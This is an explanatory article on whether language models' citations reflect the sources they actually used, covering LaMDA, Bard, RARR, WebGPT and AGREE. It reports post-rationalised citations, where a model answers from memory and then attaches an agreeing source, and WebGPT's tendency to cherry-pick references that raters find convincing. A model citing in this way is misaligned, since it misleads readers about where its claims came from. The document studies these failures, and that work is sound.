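# Language models that return their source passages: LaMDA, methods of citation and the faithfulness problem

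## What a returned source passage can tell a reader

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many products that run on such models, including AI search engines and research assistants, return an answer with citations, which are markers or links that tie parts of the answer to passages from documents. LaMDA, a dialogue model that Google described in 2022, was an early large system of this kind. A citation gives the reader a way to check the answer and suggests where the answer came from, but it can be useful for checking the answer and still mislead the reader about its origin.

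### Memory, context and retrieval

A language model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the probability of the i-th token of an answer as

p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where Q is the question, r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far, and C is the context: any further text, such as a news article, that the model receives along with the question.

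The function p comes from training. Before anyone uses the model, its developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. The weights make some continuations more likely than others, but they are not a library that the model can consult. Given the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and nothing else, a model will almost certainly write "Berlin", because much of its training text made that continuation likely. What a model can state from its weights alone is its memory (the literature says "parametric memory", because weights are parameters). Memory doesn't extend past the end of the training data, and it tends to be thin on obscure subjects. Where it runs out, the model still produces fluent text, which researchers call a hallucination when it is plausible but false or made up.

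Context works differently. A model can summarise a letter that somebody wrote this morning, provided the letter is in its context.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), retrieval fills the model's context automatically. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes RAG as two steps. A search component first finds documents that match the question, in a fixed collection or on the web, and the model then uses them to write its answer. If the system numbers the retrieved passages, the model can print "[1]" after a sentence to cite the first one.

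A model that retrieves passages still uses what it memorized in training. The same weights store that memory and process the passages, and the formula above gives a single probability that reflects both. A reader who sees the word "Berlin" can't tell from the word alone which of the two made it likely.

### Three questions about a citation

A returned source passage can help a reader check that the source exists and that the answer quotes it accurately. A model that writes a reference from memory can invent a plausible author, title and link. Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, commonly did this. Wallat and colleagues consider invented references one of the easier faults to spot, since the reader only has to look for the document. Retrieval makes checking easier still, because the system has the actual text of each passage and can display it. If the model retypes a quotation,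 however, it may still change a word or a digit.

A reader can check whether the passage supports the claim. A claim is one checkable statement, usually a sentence or part of one, and a passage supports it if someone who accepts the passage should accept the claim. The literature calls a citation correct when its passage supports the claim. A citation is incorrect if the answer misrepresents the cited document or credits it with something that only another document contains. Identifying the claim takes some care. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, the citation marker follows the single word "tallest", but the claim that needs support is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

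A citation is correct in this sense if the cited document supports the claim, even if the claim is false. Suppose a retrieved document wrongly gives Bonn as the present capital of Germany. An answer that repeats the mistake and cites the document has a correct citation. If the answer were "Berlin", citing the same document would be incorrect, even though the answer is true.

The third question is whether the model used the passage to produce its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives an example of why this can matter even when the first two questions have good answers. A medical system receives a question about drug interactions, the model answers from memory, and it then attaches a retrieved document that happens to confirm the answer. The reader believes that the answer rests on the document, but it rests on whatever the training data contained about those drugs, which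 the reader cannot inspect.

### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the question of Germany's capital, which any current model can answer from memory. Retrieval has put two documents in the context. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2 contains "Berlin has the best night-life". The model answers "Berlin" and cites both documents.

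The citation of document 2 is wrong, because a remark about night-life does not support a claim about capitals. The model may have cited it only because it contains the word "Berlin". The citation of document 1 is correct, but the model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced it from memory and then found a document that supported it. The reader can't tell which happened, because the sentence, marker and passage are the same in both cases.

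Wallat and colleagues call the second route post-rationalisation. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe it as the model writing the answer first and then attaching a citation to whatever passage looks close enough. Readers can't detect this from word order, because the citation marker usually follows the claim either way. Wallat and colleagues also apply the term to the bad citation of document 2, whereas Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, keep it for citations that are correct. The narrower sense is more useful because opening document 1 won't show a reader that anything is wrong, as opening document 2 will. Wallat and colleagues proposed post-rationalisation as a hypothesis about how models cite, and several groups have since run experiments to find out how common it is.

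Support and use can each occur without the other. The table shows the four combinations for the Berlin question. It includes one more retrieved passage, about Bonn no longer being the capital, which appears in another of Wallat and colleagues' illustrations.

| | The passage affected the claim | The passage did not affect the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the claim** | The model takes "Berlin" from document 1 and cites document 1 (faithful) | The model writes "Berlin" from memory and cites document 1 (post-rationalised) |
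| **The passage does not support the claim** | The model draws on the passage about Bonn and cites that passage | The model writes "Berlin" from memory and cites document 2, where the word occurs |

Only the top left cell meets Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation. Let A be the set of documents that the system has retrieved as context, s a statement in the answer, c the claim underlying s, and aⱼ the cited document. The citation (s, aⱼ) is faithful if:

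- aⱼ belongs to A,
- aⱼ supports c, and
- aⱼ causally affected c.

The first condition excludes any document that the system looks up only after the model has finished writing, because that document could not have influenced the claim, even though it may support it. The second condition, correctness, makes the definition stricter than the everyday meaning of "faithful". If a model misreads a passage and then cites it, the citation correctly identifies the model's source but is not faithful under this definition, because the passage does not support what the model wrote.

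*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same paper, applied the second and third conditions to the statement s. The published version applies them to the claim c, which is a sound change. If s is the single word "Berlin", document 2 contains it, and might even have made the model more likely to write it, without bearing on which city is the capital.

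Most of the difficulty is in the third condition, and Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract. Suppose the fact is in both document 1 and the model's memory. If document 1 is removed, the model may well still write "Berlin". This could mean that the document had no effect, or equally that it did have an effect but memory was enough to produce the same word without it.

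Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trace the ambiguity to the word "contribute", which can refer to a passage's text or to the knowledge the text contains. In their example, a page of software documentation correctly states that a command works in one version of pandas, a data-handling library. If the model already has that fact in its weights, deleting the page barely changes the answer. A method that scores passages by the effect of deleting them therefore gives the page a low score, just as it would an irrelevant page.

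Another test is to change the passage instead of deleting it. Abbas and colleagues treat a claim as coming from memory if the model repeats it after the retrieved passages have been edited to assert something else. The two tests can give different results for the same model. A model might write "Berlin" when it has no documents, and "Bonn" when every document in its context gives Bonn as the capital. Deletion would suggest that the model did not need document 1 for its original answer, while substitution would suggest that it was following document 1 all along. The three-part definition does not settle which of these results counts as causally affecting the claim, so any figure for how often citations are unfaithful depends partly on which test is used.

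### Sources that agree and sources that contribute

The distinction between support and use is older than the work on faithful citations. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) noted that two research communities used the word "attribution" differently. People who worked on citations and fact-checking meant finding a source that agrees with what the model wrote, which Worledge and colleagues called corroborative attribution. People who worked on explaining models meant finding the training documents that led the model to write it, which they called contributive attribution.

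A corroborative test compares a piece of the output with a source and returns 1 if the source corroborates it and 0 if it does not. "Corroborates" can mean that the output appears word for word in the source, fairly paraphrases something in it, or follows logically from it. The test does not refer to the model, so, as Worledge and colleagues point out, the same sources would corroborate the same output if a different model had produced it.

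A contributive test, by contrast, depends on the model. It scores each source from 0 to 1 for its importance to a particular model's output, by comparing that model with a hypothetical one trained on the same data minus that source. Worledge and colleagues illustrate one form of the test with a question about the diameter of the moon, to which the model answers 3,475 kilometres. If the hypothetical model would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the original figure does not follow from the new answer. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because this is the same distance in different units.

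Some tasks call for both corroborative and contributive sources. Worledge and colleagues describe a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer wants corroborative sources, such as the local statutes, to confirm that the terms are lawful, and may also want contributive sources to find out whether the draft's clauses came from contracts written for another state.

Contributive attribution originally traced what a model had learned to its training data and did not cover passages that a search engine fetches just before the model writes. In an appendix, however, Worledge and colleagues suggested extending it to text in the context by asking what the model would have written without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took up this question the following year under the name context attribution, usually treating each sentence of the context as a separate source. Abbas and colleagues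 have since used the same pair of terms for citations in retrieval systems.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which the two kinds of attribution give opposite results. A model misinterprets a fact in its context and writes something inaccurate. A corroborative search may find nothing, because nothing in the context supports the sentence, but a contributive search finds the fact that the model misread, which would help someone correct the sentence. If the model instead wrote the sentence from memory, a contributive search of the context should find nothing, even if many of the passages agree with the sentence. In these terms, a citation is faithful when its passage is both a corroborative and a contributive source.

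### Why reading the passage does not settle the third question

A reader who has both the answer and the source document can check whether the quotation is accurate and whether the passage supports the claim, but not whether the model used the passage. A model could produce the same sentence with the same citation in two runs, once from the passage and once from memory. Any judgement based only on the sentence and the passage must be the same for both runs, so neither closer reading nor a better automatic checker can distinguish them. Van Dort and Heuss observe that methods of this type test whether a source could support the claim, not whether it caused the claim.

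Close agreement between a passage and a claim is also weak evidence that the model used the passage. If the model picks its citation to fit a sentence it has already written, the agreement arises "by construction", as Abbas and colleagues put it. Asking the model whether it used the passage is not much better. Wallat and colleagues regard a citation as a kind of self-explanation, the model's own account of where its answer came from, and the reply to a follow-up question is just another such account.

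A reader can sometimes tell that a claim came from the passage by considering what the model could have memorized in training. If the passage is a private letter or a report of last night's football score, the model cannot have memorized the fact, so a detailed claim that matches the passage almost certainly came from it. Trinh and colleagues make the related point that measures of influence are easy to interpret when only the passage contains the information. A match is much weaker evidence when the model has probably memorized the fact, as with the capital of Germany and much of what people look up.

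Answering such questions requires either altering the passages and running the model again or examining the computation inside it. Researchers disagree about which is necessary. Van Dort and Heuss hold that a model's inputs and outputs alone can never reveal faithfulness, so researchers have to examine its internals. Abbas and colleagues define the origin of a claim by how changing the passages affects the answer, which requires no access to the internals. Their approach is much easier to apply on a large scale, but it only shows what the model does with an altered passage, so researchers still have to infer what it did with the original.

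## How LaMDA looked up and cited its sources

LaMDA drafted a reply from memory, then searched for evidence and rewrote the draft, often adding a link. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of dialogue models, the largest of which had 137 billion weights. Google first trained them on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web documents, with English Wikipedia making up an eighth of the mix. It then fine-tuned them by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples that people had prepared. After fine-tuning, a single model did every job in the procedure, including scoring candidate replies for safety and quality.

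### From draft to reply

Thoppilan and colleagues call the drafting phase "Base" and the phase that follows it "Research". The research phase received the conversation so far together with the draft. It wrote a line of text whose first word determined where the line went, either to a set of tools or to the user. Fine-tuning covered two kinds of step:

conversation + draft → query

conversation + draft + query + snippet → reply to the user, or another query

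LaMDA's tools return short pieces of text called snippets. In one example, the model's draft reply gives the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal as 31. The model sends the query "Rafael Nadal's age", receives the snippet "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35" and changes the age to 35. LaMDA was given tools partly because facts such as a person's age go out of date, no matter how much a model has memorized.

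The toolset consisted of a calculator, a translator and a search system. It sent each query to all three and joined the results. A tool that could not interpret the query returned nothing, as when the calculator received a query about Nadal. The search system answered some questions directly and could also return snippets from the open web, each with the URL of its page. Andriopoulos and Pouwelse (2023) point out in *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge*, their survey of such systems, that Google disclosed little else about the search system.

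LaMDA kept sending queries until it produced text addressed to the user or reached a limit the operators had set.

LaMDA drafted a reply before searching, then revised it. Thoppilan and colleagues preferred this design because it let them fine-tune LaMDA to use sources without losing the gains in safety and quality from other fine-tuning. Searching before writing would have been more obvious, and an earlier dialogue system from Facebook's researchers worked that way.

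### The sculptor and the flower arrangements

In the paper's fullest example, one of the researchers asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. LaMDA's draft answer praised her work and added that she was one of the artists who had inspired Miró. This plausible-sounding claim doesn't fit the dates. Thoppilan and colleagues put the end of Miró's active years in the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibition was in the early 1970s.

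In the research phase, LaMDA sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The search system returned a snippet from the National Gallery of Australia's online catalogue that described the course of Gascoigne's artistic life as an inspiration to people who find their calling late. LaMDA then sent the same query again and received the second-ranked snippet, from the same page, which mentioned that she had practised ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before she turned to sculpture. The final reply included the remark that "her life course is so inspiring" and a question about whether the user knew that she had been "a practitioner of Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture", followed by the address of the gallery's page.

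Neither snippet mentioned Miró, so the search did not refute the false claim. The model dropped the claim because it found no evidence for it, and replaced it with a sourced statement. The user did not see this correction, because LaMDA normally showed users neither the draft nor the queries.

LaMDA received the snippets but gave users only URLs, which it placed at the end of a message or attached to particular words. People often describe it, inaccurately, as a model that returned its source passages. Anyone who wanted to check the remark about flower arrangement had to open the gallery's page and look for the sentence. If the page had changed since the search, the text that the model received might no longer be there. GopherCite, a system that DeepMind described later in 2022, returned the quotation itself.

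Thoppilan and colleagues argue that grounding a response in a known source lets users judge the response by how reliable the source is and how faithfully the response reproduces it. A URL is enough to show users that the source is, for example, a national gallery, but they need the passage to check whether the response reproduces it faithfully.

### What the crowdworkers did

Google collected the training examples from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In an early comparison, crowdworkers talking to one another made well-supported claims more often with the toolset than without it. The researchers therefore tried to make LaMDA imitate people who look things up.

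The main dataset has 4,000 conversations with 40,000 turns. Some crowdworkers talked to LaMDA, and others went through records of earlier conversations turn by turn. They checked each of LaMDA's statements for claims that might need an outside source. They left a statement unchanged if it had no such claim, if the claim was common sense, or if it was only about the character LaMDA was playing ("I baked three cakes last week"). Otherwise they researched the claim through the same text interface to the toolset that the model would later use. They then rewrote the statement so that its claims had sources, and added URLs if they had used the open web. The queries and rewritten statements became the examples for the two kinds of step above.

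In another 1,000 conversations, totalling 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labelled the model's own queries and rewritten replies as correct or incorrect. Google used these labels to train LaMDA to rank its candidates.

### What the three measures count

For the test, LaMDA wrote replies to 784 turns from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, an existing dataset of conversations on a variety of topics. Three crowdworkers rated each reply, and the majority decided the label. Thoppilan and colleagues report three percentages on sources:

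- Groundedness is the share of replies making claims about the external world whose claims authoritative external sources can support.
- Informativeness counts the same supported replies, but as a share of all replies.
- Citation accuracy is the share of replies that give the URLs of their sources, out of all those making explicit claims about the external world. It leaves out well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs.

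A hypothetical test of 100 replies shows how LaMDA's metrics differ. Suppose that 40 are small talk ("That's a great idea") and 60 make claims about the world. Raters can confirm the claims in 45 of the 60. Ten of the 60 state only well-known facts, which leaves 50 that should have a citation. Of those 50, 30 include a URL.

| Measure | Replies that count | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 45 with supported claims | 60 with claims | 75% |
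| Informativeness | 45 with supported claims | 100 in all | 45% |
| Citation accuracy | 30 with a URL | 50 that need one | 60% |

Suppose only 15 of the 30 links lead to a page that supports the claim, so half of the citations are incorrect. All three scores can stay the same, because citation accuracy by definition requires only a URL, and a rater may have confirmed the claims elsewhere.

The rater instructions, which Thoppilan and colleagues print in an appendix, support this. Raters decide whether the conversation is understandable, whether the reply contains any factual claim, and whether it is factually correct. To judge correctness, they run their own searches and answer "No" if anything in the reply departs from the general consensus they find, or if the reply has a link that "cannot be verified/opened". A conscientious rater might have taken "verified" as a reason to compare the linked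 page with the reply, but the instructions don't require this. They contain no separate question about citations, so it is unclear how the raters produced the labels used to calculate citation accuracy.

Groundedness measures whether a claim has support somewhere, and citation accuracy measures whether it came with a link. Neither shows that the link supports the claim. Thoppilan and colleagues point to a more precise framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in which raters judge whether a source supports all the information in a reply.

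In one conversation from the appendix, a user asks how many apples are left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624. LaMDA answers that six are left and links to a page on the homework site Brainly. Because the reply includes a URL, it would presumably count as a success for citation accuracy.

### The results

The largest LaMDA model scored 73.2% on groundedness and 65% on citation accuracy. About a quarter of its factual replies therefore contained something raters could not confirm, and about a third of the replies that needed a link lacked one.

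Thoppilan and colleagues also scored the largest model at two earlier stages, when it had no access to search, which gives a baseline for judging how much of the 73.2% came from searching. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, since dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that contain a claim.

| Version of the largest model | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with a claim | Replies with an unsupported claim |
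|---|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| After fine-tuning for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| After fine-tuning to search (LaMDA) | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

A model that could not search had a groundedness of 57.9%, which was possible because a claim from memory counts as grounded if a rater can find a source for it. Size alone also raised the score. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 2 billion weights, had a groundedness of 45%. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they can memorize more uncommon facts. A high groundedness score is therefore not evidence that a model took its claims from sources.

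Fine-tuning for search added 5.3 points, about half as much as the earlier fine-tuning for quality and safety. It raised informativeness more, by almost 12 points. LaMDA stated more facts that sources could support, but the share of all replies with an unsupported claim fell only from 24% to 23%, a difference well within chance for a test of this size. Some of the rise in replies with claims may come from the rating rules, which counted any reply with a URL as containing a factual claim.

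Crowdworkers also wrote replies to samples of the same conversations. LaMDA was more informative than those who had no search tool, but Thoppilan and colleagues describe it as "still far behind" those who had one on both groundedness and informativeness. They add that the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies, so a careful researcher would presumably have been further ahead. However, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) note in *LaMDA*, Google's announcement of the work, that the test set for groundedness was deliberately difficult.

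### Mount Everest and the music adviser

Thoppilan and colleagues also tried LaMDA in two roles, teaching facts about Mount Everest while speaking as the mountain, and recommending music. The Everest role needed only an opening message in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest. Crowdworkers then held conversations, 600 turns in total, with LaMDA in each role and with versions that had received only the initial training. Others judged whether each reply suited the role and whether it was helpful, meaning that it was useful and a search confirmed its information.

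When playing Mount Everest, LaMDA gave helpful replies 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the version without fine-tuning. In the music role, the figures were 57% and 31%. Both versions stayed in character in at least 84% of their replies in each role, so fine-tuning affected helpfulness far more than staying in character. In a transcript that Thoppilan and colleagues say they cherry-picked, LaMDA, playing Everest, gives Edmund Hillary's age at the summit as 33 and links to the Wikipedia article about him.

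In about 30% of its replies, the Everest version of LaMDA stated facts that raters could not trace to any known source. The music version gave a broken link in about 7% of its replies, even though the researchers had set it to favour messages with YouTube links. They do not explain the broken links. LaMDA may have miscopied some addresses, since it wrote each URL as part of its reply, and others may have led to pages that no longer existed.

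### Did the snippets shape the replies?

LaMDA wrote its draft from memory, which suggests post-rationalisation. But it had the snippet in its context when it rewrote the draft, so the final reply did not come from memory alone. Whether a citation was faithful therefore depends on how the model changed the draft when rewriting it.

In the Gascoigne conversation, the claim about flower arrangement almost certainly came from the second snippet, since the draft didn't mention it and the reply closely followed the snippet's wording. The remark about an inspiring life course echoes the first snippet. Nadal's age almost certainly came from a snippet too, since the new figure replaced the old one.

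It is harder to tell whether an answer came from the source when the draft was already right. Asked when hybrid vehicles were invented, the version without fine-tuning or search answered "1899". LaMDA gave the same year, named Ferdinand Porsche as the engineer and linked to a car-buying site. LaMDA's draft could easily have included the year too, in which case the snippet would have confirmed a date the model had already produced without searching.

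Such a citation might still be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, which requires that the cited document causally affected the claim. Suppose LaMDA would have changed the year if the snippet had given another one, and would have dropped it, as it dropped Miró, if the search had found nothing. The year would then have come from memory, but LaMDA would have kept it because of the snippet. A reader who sees the link would probably assume that the year came from the snippet.

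LaMDA may not always have used snippets in this way. The crowdworkers whose replies it imitated had looked at the search results before citing them, but fine-tuning only made LaMDA's text more like theirs. When a draft was already correct, LaMDA could produce the right output by repeating the draft and copying the URL, even if the snippet had no effect on the claim. LaMDA's memory also influenced which sources came up. The query that led to the gallery's page contained Miró's name only because the draft had made a false claim about him.

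The direct way to test whether LaMDA's claims came from the snippet would have been to keep the draft fixed, remove or alter the snippet, and run the rewriting step again. Thoppilan and colleagues report no such experiment in the paper or its appendices. The closest they come is comparing the model before and after fine-tuning for search, but that fine-tuning changed the weights as well as giving the model snippets. The scores also measure whether sources can support the claims, not where the claims came from.

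### Limits that Google stated

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that LaMDA's replies could still misrepresent authoritative sources. They had made progress only on simple questions of fact, and they cite the conversation about apples as a failure of more complex reasoning. In another conversation, LaMDA twice resisted a user's suggestion that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, but then wrote that he had brought back moon rocks.

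"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" also lists weaknesses in the ratings. The researchers made only limited checks of crowdworkers' judgements against experts', and did not study how the crowdworkers disagreed with one another. All the fine-tuning and test data were in English. The paper points out that grounding a reply in a source does not guarantee that it is true. Cheng and Thoppilan call the work on sources "very early".

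### What early Bard did instead

In February 2023, Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* announced Bard, a chatbot that would run on LaMDA and draw on information from the web. Bard rarely cited its sources when Google opened it to users in the United States and Britain that March, though readers of the LaMDA paper might have expected it to.

*Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) introduced Bard as "a direct interface to an LLM" running on a lightweight version of LaMDA, but did not mention the research phase. LaMDA had learned to do its own searching, whereas Bard left users to check answers themselves with a "Google it" button, which suggested search queries and opened Google Search in a new tab.

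Search Engine Land reported in *Google explains why Bard rarely lists citations and links to content creators* that, according to Google's FAQ, Bard would cite a page if it quoted from it at length. Google regarded other answers as original content. This rule credits publishers for copied text, but it does little for a reader who wants to check a fact, since most factual claims are not long quotations. Bard also did not reliably follow the rule. Tom's Guide, in *Google Bard just admitted it plagiarizes content*, described an answer about computer processors that repeated the wording of a *Tom's Hardware* article without crediting it.

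Bard ran on LaMDA alone until April, when Google added PaLM, a more powerful model, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Bard launches 'Experiment updates'*. Bard was running on PaLM's successor by 21 May, when Tay (2023) reviewed it in *Google Bard*. Tay asked about the latest earthquake in Japan and got a correct answer based on information only a few hours old. The model could not have memorized something so recent, so Bard must have used the web, but it cited no sources.

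Google added numbered sources that same month. Schwartz, in *Google Bard adds genuine citations in responses and more concise summaries*, quotes Google's explanation that the numbers showed "which parts of a response match a source". One link he tried led to a page that had been gone for more than a year, and 9to5Google noted that most answers still had no sources. In September, Pinsky (2023) announced in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* that the "Google it" button now checked answers against the web and highlighted statements that search results supported or contradicted. Bard ran this check after writing an answer, so the pages it found could not have influenced that answer.

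Google later changed Bard's name to Gemini, and it now claims less for the links than the word "source" suggests. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, the links "may include content that is related to parts of Gemini's response", and some responses have no links.

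## Adding sources after, during or before writing

LaMDA drafted a reply, searched, and then revised the draft. The check that Google added to Bard in September 2023 looked for sources only after the answer was complete. A system can instead retrieve passages first and have the model cite them as it writes, or have the model select its supporting text before writing the answer. The order matters because a passage can influence a sentence only if the model receives it before finishing that sentence.

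The examples below apply all three orders to the question of where the world's largest recorded wave occurred. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes its system's answers to this question. According to one of the passages the system retrieved, the wave was 524 metres high and was caused by a landslide in Lituya Bay, Alaska, in 1958. All three examples use passages from that search. The example of citing during writing is the system's real output, and the other two are hypothetical.

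### After writing: RARR

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, describe a system that takes finished text from any language model, looks for evidence and edits the text to fit it. The name stands for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision". Most of the steps use PaLM, the Google model that later ran Bard, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs checking. RARR runs this step three times and pools the questions.
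2. Google Search finds web pages for each question. RARR cuts the pages into overlapping snippets of four sentences, and a smaller model ranks the snippets by relevance to the question.
3. For each question and snippet, PaLM states the answer that the text implies and the answer that the snippet implies, then judges whether the two agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the text. RARR rejects very large edits.
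5. RARR selects a few snippets to return with the text as its "attribution report".

Suppose a model has answered the wave question from memory and got the year wrong.

| Step | Intermediate text |
|---|---|
| Draft | The world's largest recorded wave struck Lituya Bay, Alaska, in 1964, after a landslide. |
| Questions | Where did the largest recorded wave occur? When did it strike Lituya Bay? |
| Snippet | An article on tsunamis, which puts the highest recorded wave in Lituya Bay in 1958 |
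| Agreement | The place agrees. The year disagrees. |
| Edited text | The world's largest recorded wave struck Lituya Bay, Alaska, in 1958, after a landslide. |

The snippet supports the whole edited sentence, but only the year came from it. "Lituya Bay" was in the draft before the search began. A reader who receives the sentence and the snippet can't tell which details came from the snippet.

RARR has two aims, and each needs its own measure. For attribution, raters decide whether the evidence fully supports each sentence, following the AIS framework, and the score is the share of sentences that pass. Attribution alone would be easy to maximise, since an editor could replace the text with a retrieved document, which supports itself perfectly. The second measure, preservation, guards against this. If x is the original text and y the revised text,

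preservation = intent(x, y) × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Intent is 1 if raters find that the revision completely preserves the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the number of single-character changes needed to turn x into y. Correcting 1964 to 1958 takes two changes in an 88-character sentence, so preservation is about 0.98.

*RARR* reports human ratings for three kinds of text, with 150 test passages for each combination of model and dataset. The figures below are percentages.

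| Text | Attribution before editing | Attribution after editing | Intent preserved | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 |
| PaLM's chains of reasoning | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| LaMDA's replies in conversation | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 |

The edits helped, but more than half of the sentences in every set still lacked full support. Some of that shortfall is avoidable, since the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything and still scored 88% for preservation. They also ran LaMDA's search-and-revise steps on PaLM's factual answers. Attribution rose from 18.3% to 30.4%, but the revision kept the original intent only 26% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because LaMDA was not trained to preserve a draft.

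RARR's typical mistake is relying on a snippet that is on the right subject but answers a different question. One draft correctly said that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and RARR changed the network to MeTV. Edits can also make an argument inconsistent. RARR corrected Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

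RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of these are common knowledge, but others are hallucinations.

The wording of the search affects whether RARR finds a mistake. One text contained the claim that California produces the most peaches in the United States. When the researchers used that sentence as the query, they found an article that repeated the claim. RARR's more neutral question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", led to a newer article that listed South Carolina instead. Searching with the claim itself tends to turn up sources that confirm it, and the resulting citation would look valid.

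RARR takes a lot of compute because it uses the 540-billion-weight version of PaLM to write the questions, compare the text with each snippet and make each edit. But it works with any model's text and requires no retraining.

### During writing: prompts, browsing and repeated searches

The simplest way to get citations during writing is to ask the model for them. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT two worked examples, followed by an instruction, five numbered passages of about 100 words each and a question. The model then wrote an answer with markers such as "[1][2]" after its sentences. This takes one call to the model, although the passages and examples make the prompt long.

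Ye and colleagues found several recurring faults in answers of this kind. The models put markers in the wrong place, cited passages that were relevant but did not support the sentence, and added information that was in none of the passages. Prompting a model to rely on the passages does not ensure that it will.

In OpenAI's WebGPT, an earlier system, the model found its own passages. A version of GPT-3 browsed the web by writing text commands (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). It could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find words on a page or quote an extract. If the extract was on the page, the system saved it with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved extracts, and wrote its answer from those.

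For the wave question, WebGPT might search for the largest recorded wave, open the article on tsunamis, quote the sentence about Lituya Bay and stop browsing. It would then write its answer with only the question and that extract in its context, along with whatever it had learned in training.

OpenAI trained WebGPT on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser to answer questions. It also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two of the models' answers, and used most of these to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Choosing from 64 answers gave a large improvement over producing just one, but it took much more computation because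 each attempt could involve up to 100 browsing actions.

References made the comparisons easier, because a rater could check an answer against its extracts without doing independent research. But Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure also rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not reflect the evidence fairly. In one example, WebGPT found a claim in a source that a wish can come true through the power of thought, and repeated it to the user as fact.

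WebGPT's markers also don't list everything that could have shaped an answer. In the paper's sample answer, on why some words count as "bad", the model cited only two of the five extracts it had collected, although the other three were also in its context when it wrote.

AGREE, the system that Ye and colleagues built, trains a model to cite. It relies on an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. To make a training example, the researchers gave an ordinary language model a question and five retrieved passages, and sampled several answers without citations. The entailment model then compared every sentence with every passage. Each sentence received a citation to the passage that supported it best, or no citation if none supported it well enough. The researchers scored each answer by

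G = (1/n) Σ φ(Eᵢ, sᵢ)

where n is the number of sentences, sᵢ is a sentence, Eᵢ is the passage or passages it cites, and φ is the entailment model's verdict. They kept the answer with the highest score and fine-tuned the model to reproduce it, including the citations and a list of the sentences without support. About 4,500 questions were enough, and none needed a reference answer.

After this training, the model could identify its own unsupported sentences, and AGREE used them as new search queries. It added the results to the passages already cited and had the model write the whole answer again, up to a limit of four passes. The wave question shows the loop at work:

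| Stage | What AGREE retrieved or wrote |
|---|---|
| First search | Passage 1, on the history of Lituya Bay, which does not call the wave the largest |
| First answer | "The world's largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska", with no citation |
| Second search | Passages 2 and 3, from articles on megatsunamis and tsunamis |
| Final answer | The same sentence, now citing passage 3, followed by details of the landslide from passage 2 |

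The opening sentence is the same in both answers. The model first wrote it before passage 3 was in its context, perhaps by combining passage 1 with the wording of the question, or perhaps from memory. It could then cite passage 3 for the sentence. Since the model rewrote the answer from scratch, passage 3 could have influenced the final wording, but the model clearly did not need it to produce the sentence. The details of the landslide appear only in the final answer, so they are much more likely to have come from their source.

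AGREE's training examples have the same weakness. The entailment model added the citations after the sentences were written, by matching each sentence to a passage. The fine-tuned model therefore learned to cite a passage that agrees with the sentence, which may not be the passage that led to it.

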